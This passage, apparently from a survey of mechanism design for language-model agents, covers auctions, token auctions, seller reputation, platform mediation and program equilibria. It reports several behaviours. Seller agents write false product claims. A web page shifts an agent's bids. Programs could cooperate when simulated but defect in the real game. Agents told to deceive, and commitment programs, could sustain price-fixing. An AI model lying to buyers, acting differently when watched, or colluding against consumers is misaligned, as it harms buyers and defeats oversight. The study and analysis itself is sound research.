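Some agents named the mechanism and its dominant strategy, although the prompts mentioned neither. The right answer may therefore have come from their training data, in which case the agents could do worse with a mechanism that nobody has written about.

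Agents can misstate their values slightly without making an auction less efficient. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), the winning agent in a strategy-proof auction bid its exact value in only one of 30 trials with an older Llama model, but in all 30 with a newer one. Both models reached the efficient outcome every time because the agent with the highest value still bid the most.

### A rising price instead of a sealed bid

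How agents submit bids can matter as much as the payment rule. In an *ascending clock auction*, the price rises step by step, and each bidder decides whether to stay or leave. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which its final rival dropped out. If each bidder stays until the price reaches what the item is worth to it, the result is the same as in a second-price auction.

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) compared the two formats in auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. They deliberately chose older models that still made mistakes.

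| Model | Average underbidding, sealed bid | Average underbidding, clock |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 27B** | $5.30 | $0.30 |
| **GPT-4o** | $3.30 | $0.50 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | $1.60 | $1.20 |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | $0.50 | $0.10 |

This is probably because the clock auction is *obviously strategy-proof*, a property that the economist Shengwu Li defined in 2017. At any point where an agent might abandon the honest strategy, the worst result of continuing is at least as good as the best result of abandoning it. Suppose an agent values the item at $10 and the clock shows $6. The agent earns nothing if it leaves now, and the worst it can do by planning to stay until $10 is also to earn nothing. It can therefore see, without thinking about its rivals, that staying is safe.

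A sealed bid does not have this property. An honest bid of $10 might earn nothing, while a bid of $8 might earn $10 if every rival bids zero. To see that honesty is still best, an agent has to compare the two bids against the same rival bids, one case at a time. Many of the models did not make this comparison and planned to bid slightly below their value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. Such plans appeared in GPT-4o's responses about as often in second-price auctions (68%) as in first-price ones (66%).

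The clock also replaces one hard question with a series of yes-or-no choices, so the experiment does not prove that obviousness caused the improvement. But explanations that addressed the same difficulty helped too. When Zhu and colleagues explained what happens if a bid wins or loses, the average error in sealed bids fell from $3.20 to $1.29. A reminder that a bid determines whether you win, not what you pay, reduced it to $1.95. Neither effect is quite significant after correction for all 20 prompts tested. Asking the models to think about their rivals' bids made them worse, so more reasoning does not always help when the best strategy does not depend on others.

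Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were off by only $0.03 on average with sealed bids, so the format had little left to improve. But they could still misinterpret the rules. When Zhu and colleagues described the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In most of these cases, it had mistaken the auction for a first-price auction and correctly worked out the best bid for that. The two GPT-5 models tested were unaffected. Designers should therefore test the exact wording of the rules on the models that will use them.

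### Auctioning the next word

Some mechanisms allocate influence over what a language model writes. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, consider two advertisers, an airline and a resort, that could share one advert for a holiday in Hawaii. Each has its own language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). The *token auction* works as follows:

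1. Each advertiser gives the platform access to its model and submits a single number as its bid.
2. The platform averages the models' probabilities for the next token, weighted by the bids.
3. It draws a token from this average, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the advert is complete.

Suppose the airline's model starts with "Fly" 80% of the time and otherwise with "Experience", while the resort's model starts with "Fly" only 10% of the time. If the airline bids 2 and the resort bids 1, the chance of "Fly" is

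(2/3) · 80% + (1/3) · 10% ≈ 57%.

A higher bid always moves the result towards the bidder's own model. This property, called *monotonicity*, makes a version of the second-price rule possible. For example, the platform might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and write "Fly" if the number is below 0.57. If it draws 0.45, an airline bid of 1 would have been just enough, because it would have given "Fly" a 45% chance. The airline therefore pays 1 for this token instead of its bid of 2. If the draw is below 0.1, "Fly" would have come up without the airline's bid, so the airline pays nothing.

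Dütting and colleagues assume only that an advertiser prefers results that are clearly closer to its own model's probabilities, so they do not need to know how much each text is worth to it. For example, an advertiser that wants "Fly" 60% of the time prefers 50% to 30%, but it could prefer either 50% or 80%, because one is too low and the other too high.

These incentives cover the bids but not the models, which leaves room for manipulation. Suppose an advertiser wants "Fly" 60% of the time, its rival's model uses it 20% of the time, and both bid the same. If the advertiser's model is honest, the combined output uses "Fly" 40% of the time, and no bid, however high, would raise that to 60%. The advertiser can get exactly 60% by submitting a model that always outputs "Fly". Dütting and colleagues consider such manipulation impractical, but it may be practical for more capable agents acting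 for advertisers.

*Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) objects that the auction also needs a lot of communication, because it uses each advertiser's preferences for every token. Later designs work with larger units of text. *LLM-Auction* (2025) uses a first-price auction, in which winners pay their own bids, and relies on monotonicity to make truthful bidding optimal in its model of advertisers. Bidders that maximise profit would instead gain by bidding below their value.

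### When nobody can check the truth

In auctions, honesty concerns an agent's own preferences. Sellers can also lie about facts that a marketplace often cannot check, such as whether a jacket is waterproof. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which language models wrote product listings based on real catalogues. Even when the models were prompted to be honest, 63% to 80% of the claims they added were false.

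The platform in these simulations sees only complaints. Some misled buyers never complain, and about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Each round, a seller's reputation r, which lies between 0 and 1, recovers slightly and then falls by

c · (1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ),

where D is the share of buyers who complain and c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ, here 7.5%, forgives roughly as many complaints as an honest seller might receive. λ, here 3.6, makes the same excess of complaints cost a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as one with none. The reason is that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so complaints understate the harm it does. The platform cannot estimate λ from complaints alone and has to assume how much less carefully buyers look.

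Under this rule, sellers with worse reputations sell less. Honest sellers kept all their sales with the rule's forgiveness threshold, but only 89% without it. A perfectly calculating seller could use the threshold to mislead about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. When Yang and colleagues told language models to exploit the threshold, the models lied far too much and lost their reputations.

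Lying now reduced sales, but this penalty alone barely changed how much the models lied. They became more honest only when the researchers added a note after each fall in reputation, asking the model to reconsider its possible causes. When the note stayed in the model's memory, the share of false claims fell to 16% for Gemma 3 27B and 20% for Llama 3.3 70B. A generic note at the same moments had no effect. Explaining the penalty in the prompt led the models to talk about correcting themselves, but about half of their claims were still false.

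These models did not find their best response unaided, so theory that assumes they would predicts their behaviour poorly. A platform cannot insert notes into its sellers' agents, but a seller that loses sales has a reason to add one itself. The penalty still protects buyers from agents that keep lying, because those agents lose sales. Yang and colleagues did not test sellers that collude, for instance by filing false complaints about a rival.

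Paid advice raises a similar problem. Suppose an AI agent recommends a plan, and another model later judges how good the advice was and sets the agent's payment. If the judge reads the agent's own report, the report may persuade it. Della Penna (2026) proposes in *Beyond Self-Resolution* letting advice influence the decision but not the assessment that determines its author's pay. The assessment could instead use test results, later audits or other advisers' reports.

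Some influence may remain. Let γ be what an adviser's payment gives it to gain from honesty, D its outside interest in the decision, L the most that a different assessment could change its payment, and ε the influence of its own report on the assessment. Honesty remains best if

**γ > D + 2Lε.**

With γ = 0.3, D = 0.1 and L = 1, ε must be below 0.1. Paying ten times as much multiplies γ and L by ten but leaves D unchanged, which raises the limit on ε to 0.145. The limit stays below 0.15 however large the payment. Higher pay can therefore outweigh an adviser's outside interests, but it cannot make up for an assessment that the adviser controls.

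### Whose preferences does an agent report?

All these mechanisms take an agent's preferences as given, but a language model's preferences depend partly on its prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that the VCG mechanism fails for agents with such *prompt-dependent preferences*. In one sense the mechanism still works, because an agent does best to report whatever values it holds at the time, but these may not be its principal's values.

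Suppose a principal values a block of computing time at 10 and a rival values it at 12. The principal's agent reads a web page that convinces it the block is worth 14. It honestly bids 14, wins and pays 12. The principal loses 2, and the block goes to the user who values it less, although both agents followed their dominant strategies.

Even instructions that should be irrelevant can affect bids. A bidder's attitude to risk should not matter when truthful bidding is the dominant strategy. Yet in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, telling the older models to be risk-averse raised their average error from $3.20 to $4.71.

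Designers cannot reliably solve this problem by adding incentives to the prompt. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a bonus promised only in text changes what an agent believes without changing what it receives. The promise's effect depends on how sensitive the model is to such text, and disappears when the agent's context is reset unless the agent has stored the promise.

If an agent honestly reports the values in its prompt, a strategy-proof mechanism ensures that its principal cannot gain by writing false ones, since that would amount to lying to the mechanism. The learning bidders described earlier were an exception because they did not bid truthfully. A seller whose product page the agent reads, however, may well gain by changing the agent's preferences, and the mechanism's payments do not discourage this.

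## Can a platform steer which agents are deployed and what they know?

The mechanisms in the last section apply to agents that principals have already chosen. To choose an agent, each principal picks a model, writes its prompt, and decides which tools and data it can use. Madmon and Tennenholtz call this earlier stage the *agent design game*. The players are the principals, and their actions are the agents they could deploy. A principal's payoff is what it expects to earn from the agents' interaction, minus the cost of its own agent.

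Principals' choices of agents depend on one another because no model is best against every opponent. In *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) had 13 language models play more than 80,000 games of bargaining, price negotiation and persuasion. When the second player in a bargaining game used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first did best with Mistral Large, which ranked 11th of 13 in that role overall. A platform can try to influence which agents principals choose without changing how those agents trade.

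### A tool that mostly moves money

In an example by Madmon and Tennenholtz, two principals send agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and principal 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The columns show principal 1's options, the rows show principal 2's, and principal 1's payoff comes first.

| | Principal 1 uses strong | Principal 1 uses cheap |
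|---|---|---|
| **Principal 2 uses strong** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Principal 2 uses cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Principal 2 uses strong, with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Principal 2 uses cheap, with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Principal 1 earns more with the cheap model in every row, and principal 2 earns most with the cheap model and the tool in both columns. These are dominant strategies, and when both principals follow them, each earns 3.90, for a total welfare of 7.80. With strong models and no tool, both would earn more (3.91 and 4.23), and total welfare would rise to 8.14.

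If the platform bans the tool, the cheap model is still dominant for both principals. They earn 4.62 and 3.85, and welfare is 8.47, the highest in the table. But the ban is not a Pareto improvement, because Principal 2 earns 0.05 less than without it.

The ban helps because the tool is mainly a way of taking a larger share. With two cheap models, the tool raises the joint value of the contract from 10 to 10.24 but costs 0.91 to run. Principal 2 still uses it because its own share of the value rises from 45% to 53%. Banning a tool that creates more value than it costs could reduce welfare. A fee is more flexible, since a principal that gets enough value from the tool can pay the fee and keep using it. Here, a fee of 0.06 would be enough to make principal 2 give up the tool.

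Online shops already restrict agents. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, from shopping on its site, citing security, privacy and transparency. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship. A platform's restrictions may therefore serve the platform more than its users.

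Agents can also get around a platform's restrictions by using other sites. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that eBay prohibits agents that place orders without human review and has begun to block some agents from browsing. Muse then sometimes sent users to other sites that copied eBay's listings. Courts may also limit how platforms can restrict agents. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that a US appeals court left in place a ruling that lets the AI company Perplexity shop on Amazon for its users.

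A platform could also restrict models for fairness. For instance, giving everyone the same model would remove the gap seen in Project Deal between the prices that stronger and weaker models negotiated.

### Promises that cost nothing

The difficulty in the earlier game, where two principals choose a communication format, is that it has several equilibria. A mediator that wants both principals to choose free-form language could promise to pay 8 to any principal that does so while the other chooses the protocol. That principal would then earn 6 instead of losing 2.

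| | Free-form | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **Free-form** | 5, 3 | 6, −2 |
| **Protocol** | −2, 6 | 3, 5 |

Free-form language is now a dominant strategy for both principals. By choosing it, principal 1 earns 5 instead of −2 if principal 2 also chooses free-form language, and 6 instead of 3 if principal 2 chooses the protocol. Principal 2 earns 3 instead of −2 if principal 1 chooses free-form language, and 6 instead of 5 if principal 1 chooses the protocol. Both choose free-form language, so the mediator never has to pay.

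Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, give a general formula for the cost of this method. To make an outcome z the result of dominant strategies, a mediator must be ready to pay

k(z) = Σ max [uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z)],

where the maximum is over agent i's actions xᵢ. This is the sum of what each agent could gain by abandoning z alone. The cost is therefore zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium.

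Other outcomes require actual payments. In the contract example, getting both principals to use strong models without the tool would cost (4.84 − 3.91) + (5.04 − 4.23) = 1.74, although it raises welfare by only 0.34. Getting them to use cheap models without the tool would cost just 0.05. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation would cost 4 a round, the same amount it adds to welfare. These payments are transfers, so they do not reduce welfare themselves, but the mediator must fund them.

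The method works only if the mediator can see what each principal chose and the principals believe it would pay. While agents are still learning, the mediator will also have to make some payments, because agents will sometimes choose the wrong format. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) shows that no mediator can reliably steer low-regret learners if its total payments are capped, although the average payment per round can shrink to zero.

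### Recommendations

The promise also always favours principal 1, who earns 5 while principal 2 earns 3. Recommending a format by coin toss, as in the first section, is fairer, because each principal then earns 4 on average. But a recommendation alone leaves the old equilibria in place, including the one in which both ignore the coin and pick at random. The mediator can remove them by promising payments that support whichever format the coin selects. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that combining recommendations with promised payments in this way can secure any correlated equilibrium at no cost.

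Language models seem to respond well to mediators. *GT-HarmBench* compared five remedies on six models and found that a mediator raised the share of welfare-maximising play the most, by 0.31, while binding contracts raised it the least, by 0.03. With the mediator, the share of play that matched a Nash equilibrium fell slightly, so some models may have followed recommendations that were not in their own interest. A designer can't count on agents that pursue their principals' interests more consistently to do the same.

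### A test on bargaining data

Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested two kinds of mediation on the bargaining data from *GLEE*. Two principals, Alice and Bob, each choose one of the 13 models to bargain for them over a sum of money that shrinks with delay, and Alice's agent makes the first offer. Without mediation, there is only one equilibrium in which neither principal randomises. In it, Alice uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Bob uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and welfare is about 0.073.

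In the first test, the platform allowed only Google's Gemini models, excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash, and this raised welfare by about 11%. Allowing every Gemini model could have made users worse off, because there is then a second equilibrium in which both principals choose 1.5 Flash and welfare is lower than with no restriction.

In the second test, the platform left all 13 models available. It recommended a pair of models at random, using probabilities chosen to maximise welfare minus payments, and gave out vouchers if both principals followed the recommendation. Welfare rose by about 30%, to 0.095. The vouchers cost 0.0073, or about 10% of the original welfare, so the net gain was about 20%. Nearly all the voucher money went to Alice, for accepting one particular pair.

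The percentages make these gains look larger than they are. The payoffs come from a chart that shows results relative to the average outcome, so a welfare of 0.073 does not mean the principals earned only 7% of the money. If the payoffs are fractions of the sum being divided, the restriction added less than 1% of that sum and the vouchers about 2%. The models are also old, and the mediator knew every payoff in advance. The test shows the method can be applied to real data about models, but not that a platform would gain much from it.

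### Choosing what agents know

A mediator can also influence choices by controlling information. In *information design*, a mediator with relevant information commits in advance to a rule for what it will tell each agent in each case. Each agent then updates its beliefs and does what is best for itself.

Suppose one in three products is good. A good product is worth 2 to a buyer and a bad one is worth nothing. The price is 1, and the seller has no costs. The buyer cannot tell good products from bad ones, but the platform can.

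| What the platform tells the buyer | Chance of a sale | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Which products are good** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **To buy every good product and half of the bad ones** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

A product recommended under the third rule is good half the time, so it is worth 1 on average, just enough to justify the price. In general, if a share p of products is good and a good one is worth v, the best rule for the seller recommends bad products with probability

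q = (p / (1 − p)) · (v − 1),

or always, if this is above 1. (The formula comes from work that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011.) Welfare is 2/3 under both the second and the third rule. The platform's choice between them therefore decides only who gets it, and a platform that earns a commission on each sale has a reason to choose the third.

A platform can also use information to keep agents from all doing the same thing. Suppose two developers must each decide how adventurous their agents' answers should be. The platform knows what users prefer, θ, and wants the developers to match it on average without being identical. In one version of Madmon and Tennenholtz's formula for this problem, the platform recommends 0.75θ + e to one developer and 0.75θ − e to the other, where e is random noise that cancels out in the average. If the platform chooses the right amount of noise,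 each recommendation is the developer's best estimate of θ, so the developer does best to follow it.

### When exact information reduces trade

Theory of this kind assumes that agents respond perfectly to what they learn. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested how ten language models respond. In the main experiments, every agent in a market ran on the same model and was told to maximise its own gain. The researchers kept the markets and rules the same and changed only what agents knew about one another.

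In the trading game, two agents with different stocks of two goods negotiated an exchange. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers simultaneously submitted one price each. Agents knew either only the rankings (which good the other agent preferred, or the order of buyers' values and sellers' costs) or both the rankings and the exact values. The table shows the percentage of the possible gains that agents achieved for some of the models.

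| Market | Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trade** | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| **Trade** | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| **Trade** | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| **Trade** | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| **Auction** | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| **Auction** | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| **Auction** | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| **Auction** | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

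Knowing another agent's exact values can reduce the total gains from trade. Suppose agent A values each unit of X at 20 and each unit of Y at 80, while agent B values X at 80 and Y at 20. If A gives two X for two Y, each agent gains 120. If A gives only one X for two Y, A gains 140 and B gains 40, so the total falls from 240 to 180. If A knows only that B prefers X to Y, it cannot tell whether B would benefit from the second deal, but if A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain 40 and may well accept.

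Erdogan and colleagues call an offer *extractive* if, compared with the previous offer, it raises the proposer's gain but lowers both the other agent's gain and the total. In markets that gave agent B more room for such offers, GPT-6 Sol agents made 0.63 of them per negotiation when they knew only rankings and 1.50 when they knew exact values. GPT-6 Luna agents also made more extractive offers when they knew exact values, yet they achieved a higher total gain.

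In the auctions, exact values reduced the gains for nine of the ten models. The rules match the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest asking price, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price, and trading stops at the first pair that fails this test. With every model, the matched pairs could have produced over 99% of the possible gains, but the agents lost gains by demanding too much.

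Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and a seller's cost is 40. If each knows both numbers, the seller might ask for 70 and the buyer might offer 50, so no trade takes place. Any price from 40 to 80 is an equilibrium if both submit it, so they face the same problem as the principals choosing a format. An agent that does not know the gap between the buyer's value and the seller's cost has more reason to submit a price close to its own value or cost.

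Telling agents each other's exact values can also produce more deals but less equal ones. When GPT-5.1 agents bargained as buyer and seller over a single item with a limit of four messages, they reached a deal 70% of the time if they knew only that some price would benefit both, and 93% of the time if they knew both values. But the deals were much more one-sided. With a limit of two messages, where the second agent can only accept or reject the first agent's offer, GPT-5.1 sellers that went first got 69% of the gain without exact values and 97% with them.

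### When exact information helps

Detailed information is more useful when good trades are hard to find. With ten goods instead of two, giving agents exact values improved results for nine of the ten models and barely changed them for the tenth. GPT-5.1 agents' share of the possible gains rose from 64% to 80%.

It also matters who gets the information. In another experiment, a third copy of the model acted as a mediator, proposing a trade that would maximise the total gain, and both agents had to accept it. In the same markets, agents that negotiated directly did better with rankings than with exact values, while the mediator did best with exact values and came close to the maximum. With less information, direct negotiation worked better than the mediator, because the agents could learn from each other's replies. A platform may therefore do best by collecting exact values for a mediator and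 keeping them from the other side. Principals would have to trust the platform not to pass them on, and they might report false values to get better proposals.

These results may depend on the experimental conditions, since the models used little reasoning and the agents had no earlier markets to learn from. Agents that repeatedly lost auction trades by demanding too much might learn to demand less. However, the auction result does not depend on agents being copies of one another. When Erdogan and colleagues mixed four models in pairs, exact values reduced the gains in auctions for all six combinations, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

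### Objections to mediation

One objection is that markets often correct themselves, and a badly designed intervention can stifle useful experiments. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept this, and argue for research into when mediation is needed. Their own examples suggest part of an answer. Principals who keep choosing mismatched formats have every reason to find a solution without help. In the contract example, however, each principal's harmful choice is a dominant strategy, so experience will not lead them away from it. They would need a mediator or a binding agreement with each other. (The next section covers contracts between agents.)

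Mediation also helps some parties at the expense of others. Principal 2 loses 0.05 when the platform bans the price tool, and a rule that allows only Gemini models takes business from every other developer. Madmon and Tennenholtz reply that a mediator can require that nobody loses, and can count outsiders such as tool providers as players. This is easy to arrange in the contract example, because principal 1 gains 0.72 from the ban and could compensate principal 2. It is harder when the mediator does not know what each party would have earned without mediation.

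### The Poisoned Apple

Someone may also manipulate the mediator. Shapira and colleagues call a new model a *Poisoned Apple* if nobody ends up using it but its release changes the regulator's rules in a way that helps one side and hurts the other.

In the main example, Alice and Bob each bargain using one of four models, and a regulator picks the rules that lead to the most equal split. Alice then releases a fifth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which both sides may use.

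| | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the release** | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| **After the release, under the old rules** | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| **After the release, under the new rules** | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

Under the old rules, Alice would use the new model and the split would become less equal. The regulator therefore changes the rules so that each side learns how much the other loses from delay. Under these rules neither side uses the new model, but Alice earns 0.03 more than before its release and Bob earns 0.04 less.

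The regulator cannot avoid this by considering only the models that people actually use. Once the new model fell out of use, the regulator would restore the old rules, Alice would start using the model again, and the regulator would have to change the rules again.

Among more than 50,000 simulated releases for each type of game and regulatory goal, many helped one side and hurt the other, and up to about three in ten of those were Poisoned Apples. Allowing the regulator to ban one model made them more common. In bargaining games where the regulator wanted fairness, the share rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. Banning the new model would have solved the problem in the example above, but a regulator with only one ban may already be using it on another model. The release can then change both the best rules and the best model to ban. The share eventually falls as the regulator can ban more models.

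These figures come from calculations, not observed manipulation. The developers did not release the 13 models to influence a regulator, and a real developer would need to predict how a release would change the rules. The simulated regulator also knows every payoff and changes the rules for even a tiny improvement. A real regulator would probably change them less often, which would make it harder to manipulate but slower to respond when a new model does harm.

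## Can agents commit themselves to cooperate?

A platform can steer agents only if it has the power to restrict them or the money to pay them. Where no such platform exists, agents can sometimes change the game themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone to cooperate is not credible, because the agent that makes it still gets a higher payoff by defecting. With a *commitment*, the agent instead gives up some of its options, or lowers its own payoff from them, before play begins.

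### A contract that makes cooperation dominant

Suppose the two agents that share a data service sign an enforceable contract. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector must pay the cooperator 3.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A earns 3 by cooperating, whatever B does. Defecting earns A only 2 if B cooperates and 1 if B defects. Cooperation is now a dominant strategy for both agents, and when both cooperate, neither has to pay. Any payment above 2 would work, because an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. If the contract takes effect only when both sign, each has a reason to sign, since each earns 3 with the contract and 1 without it. An outside mediator would have to spend money to get the same result, because it can only reward cooperation, whereas the contract takes money from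 the defector.

The idea extends beyond this game. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) studied learning agents that can sign contracts in games where their actions change a shared environment. They proved that if the agents can observe everything and have a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal. (An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent relies on a threat that it would not carry out.) Learning agents may still fail to find such an equilibrium, and they developed a training method to get high welfare in practice. Language models may not respond much to contracts, judging by the small effect of binding contracts in *GT-HarmBench*.

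### Promises that reduce welfare

Two separate promises can produce the same payoffs as this contract. If each agent promises to pay the other 3 for cooperating, the payments cancel when both cooperate, and when one defects, only the defector pays. But each agent chooses its own promise, so it can promise less. If B promises 3 and A promises only 2.10, both still cooperate, but A earns 3.90 and B earns 2.10.

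*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example in which a promise lowers welfare. To adapt it to AI agents, suppose two of them need the same server, which crashes if both use it at the same time.

| | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Agent 1 goes ahead** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

Welfare is highest, at 3, if agent 1 waits and agent 2 goes ahead. Suppose agent 1 promises agent 2 a payment of 20 if this happens. Waiting would then leave agent 1 with −19 whenever agent 2 goes ahead, so agent 1 does better to go ahead whatever agent 2 does. The promise looks generous but works as a threat, because agent 2 now does best to wait. Agent 1 earns 2 instead of 1, welfare falls to 2, and agent 1 never pays anything.

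Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie had already proved that in some games every equilibrium with such promises is inefficient, even though the original game had an efficient one.

Geffner and colleagues solve this by making agents commit in small steps. In each stage, agents can add only a small, capped amount to their binding pledges, and the next stage happens only if all of them agree. Suppose two agents use an old data format and could switch to a new one. If neither switches, both earn 0. If only one switches, each loses 2. If both switch, agent 1 gains 10 and agent 2 loses 3. If pledges are unlimited, agent 1 has no reason to offer agent 2 more than the 1 needed to make switching an equilibrium. Agent 2 then ends up with −2, which is worse than if neither had switched.

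If pledges are capped at 1 per stage, agent 1 can pledge 1 in each of six stages, and then both agents switch and earn 4 and 3. If either agent deviates, both stop pledging and keep the old format. No single pledge can change that outcome, because an agent that switches alone loses 2. In the server example, agent 1 would need twelve stages to build its threat, and agent 2 could end the process after the first stage.

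Apart from some degenerate cases, this procedure can reach any welfare-maximising outcome that makes every agent better off than the starting equilibrium, but it does not determine which of these outcomes the agents reach. The agents could also stop after five pledges and earn 5 and 2, so they may disagree about when to stop. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as an equal split of the gains.

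### Programs that read each other

Contracts and pledges need someone to enforce them. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that computer programs can sometimes do without an enforcer. Two users each submit a program that will play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. Suppose both submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

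Both programs cooperate, and each user earns 3. If one user submits anything else, the other's program defects, and that user earns at most 1. Neither user gains by changing only their own program, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which users choose programs. The users achieve cooperation without a contract or future rounds in which to punish a defector.

However, the programs have to match exactly. If one of them contains an extra blank line, both defect and each user earns 1, although both wanted to cooperate. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, therefore proposed a program that looks at what the other program does instead of how its author wrote it:

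1. With a small probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and do the same.

When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another. With ε = 0.05, the chain takes 20 steps on average to reach a program that cooperates without simulating. The program before it copies that choice, and so on back to the start, so both always cooperate. A program that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time, for an average payoff of 1.2 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperating is the best response to Oesterheld's program for any ε below 1/3. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat in repeated games.

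The repair has limits. The program cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, though defecting would earn it more. It also relies on the other program behaving the same way in a simulation as in the real game. A program that could tell simulation from reality would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that the repair does not work well with more than two agents. With three, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, and the simulations can multiply faster than they randomly stop.

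Another kind of program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will. Two such programs cooperate with each other, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Different kinds of cooperative program can also fail to cooperate with one another. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program cooperates with several proof-based programs but not with all of them. For instance, a proof-based program might cooperate only with a partner that defects against defectors at least 97% of the time. With ε = 0.05, Oesterheld's program does so only 95% of the time, so the two don't cooperate.

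### Language models that read and write strategies

To use such programs, an agent must be able to work out what another agent's code will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this with 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Language models had to predict from the code alone whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and strategy names removed, and 84% of the time with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by their names. Models did worse on programs that use chance, as Oesterheld's does. Current models would probably do better, since they are much stronger at programming.

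Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, all using the open model Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. Over ten stages, each agent rewrote its program after seeing the other's previous one, and the programs could also read each other during play. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other agent, and some to use deception where it helped.

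The deceptive agents did not earn substantially more than their opponents, and the honest ones lost only a moderate amount to exploitation. But the programs read each other's code mostly in the first stage. After that, they mainly reacted to past moves, and in the prisoner's dilemma they simplified into variants of tit-for-tat. Any cooperation therefore probably came more from repetition than from transparency, and the experiment does not show that language models would find a program equilibrium in a single round. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite a 2020 finding that transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not learn to cooperate.

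To see which agents would last, the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the initial mix. In a harder game, where agents collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the agents told only to maximise their payoff always took over. Whether honest agents last therefore depends partly on the game. The simulation compared only three types, so other types might beat all of them.

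In practice, an agent would also need to know that the program it has read is the one that will run. A principal could show a cooperative program and then let a language model decide instead.

### Threats, cartels and races

The power to commit can also support outcomes that are unfair or harm others. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can give agents any feasible payoffs, provided each gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. Agents A and B could therefore submit programs under which A always cooperates and B defects 60% of the time, with each program defecting if the other agent submits a different one. B would get 4.2 on average and A only 1.2, but A would have no reason to switch, because any other program would get it at most 1.

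Sellers could use commitments to fix prices. In the pricing market described earlier, a seller that undercuts the monopoly price gains about 0.074 in that round. A contract with a fine of 0.08 for undercutting would therefore sustain the monopoly price, even between sellers that place no value on future profits. Courts do not enforce price-fixing contracts, but sellers whose programs can read each other would not need a court to enforce their agreement.

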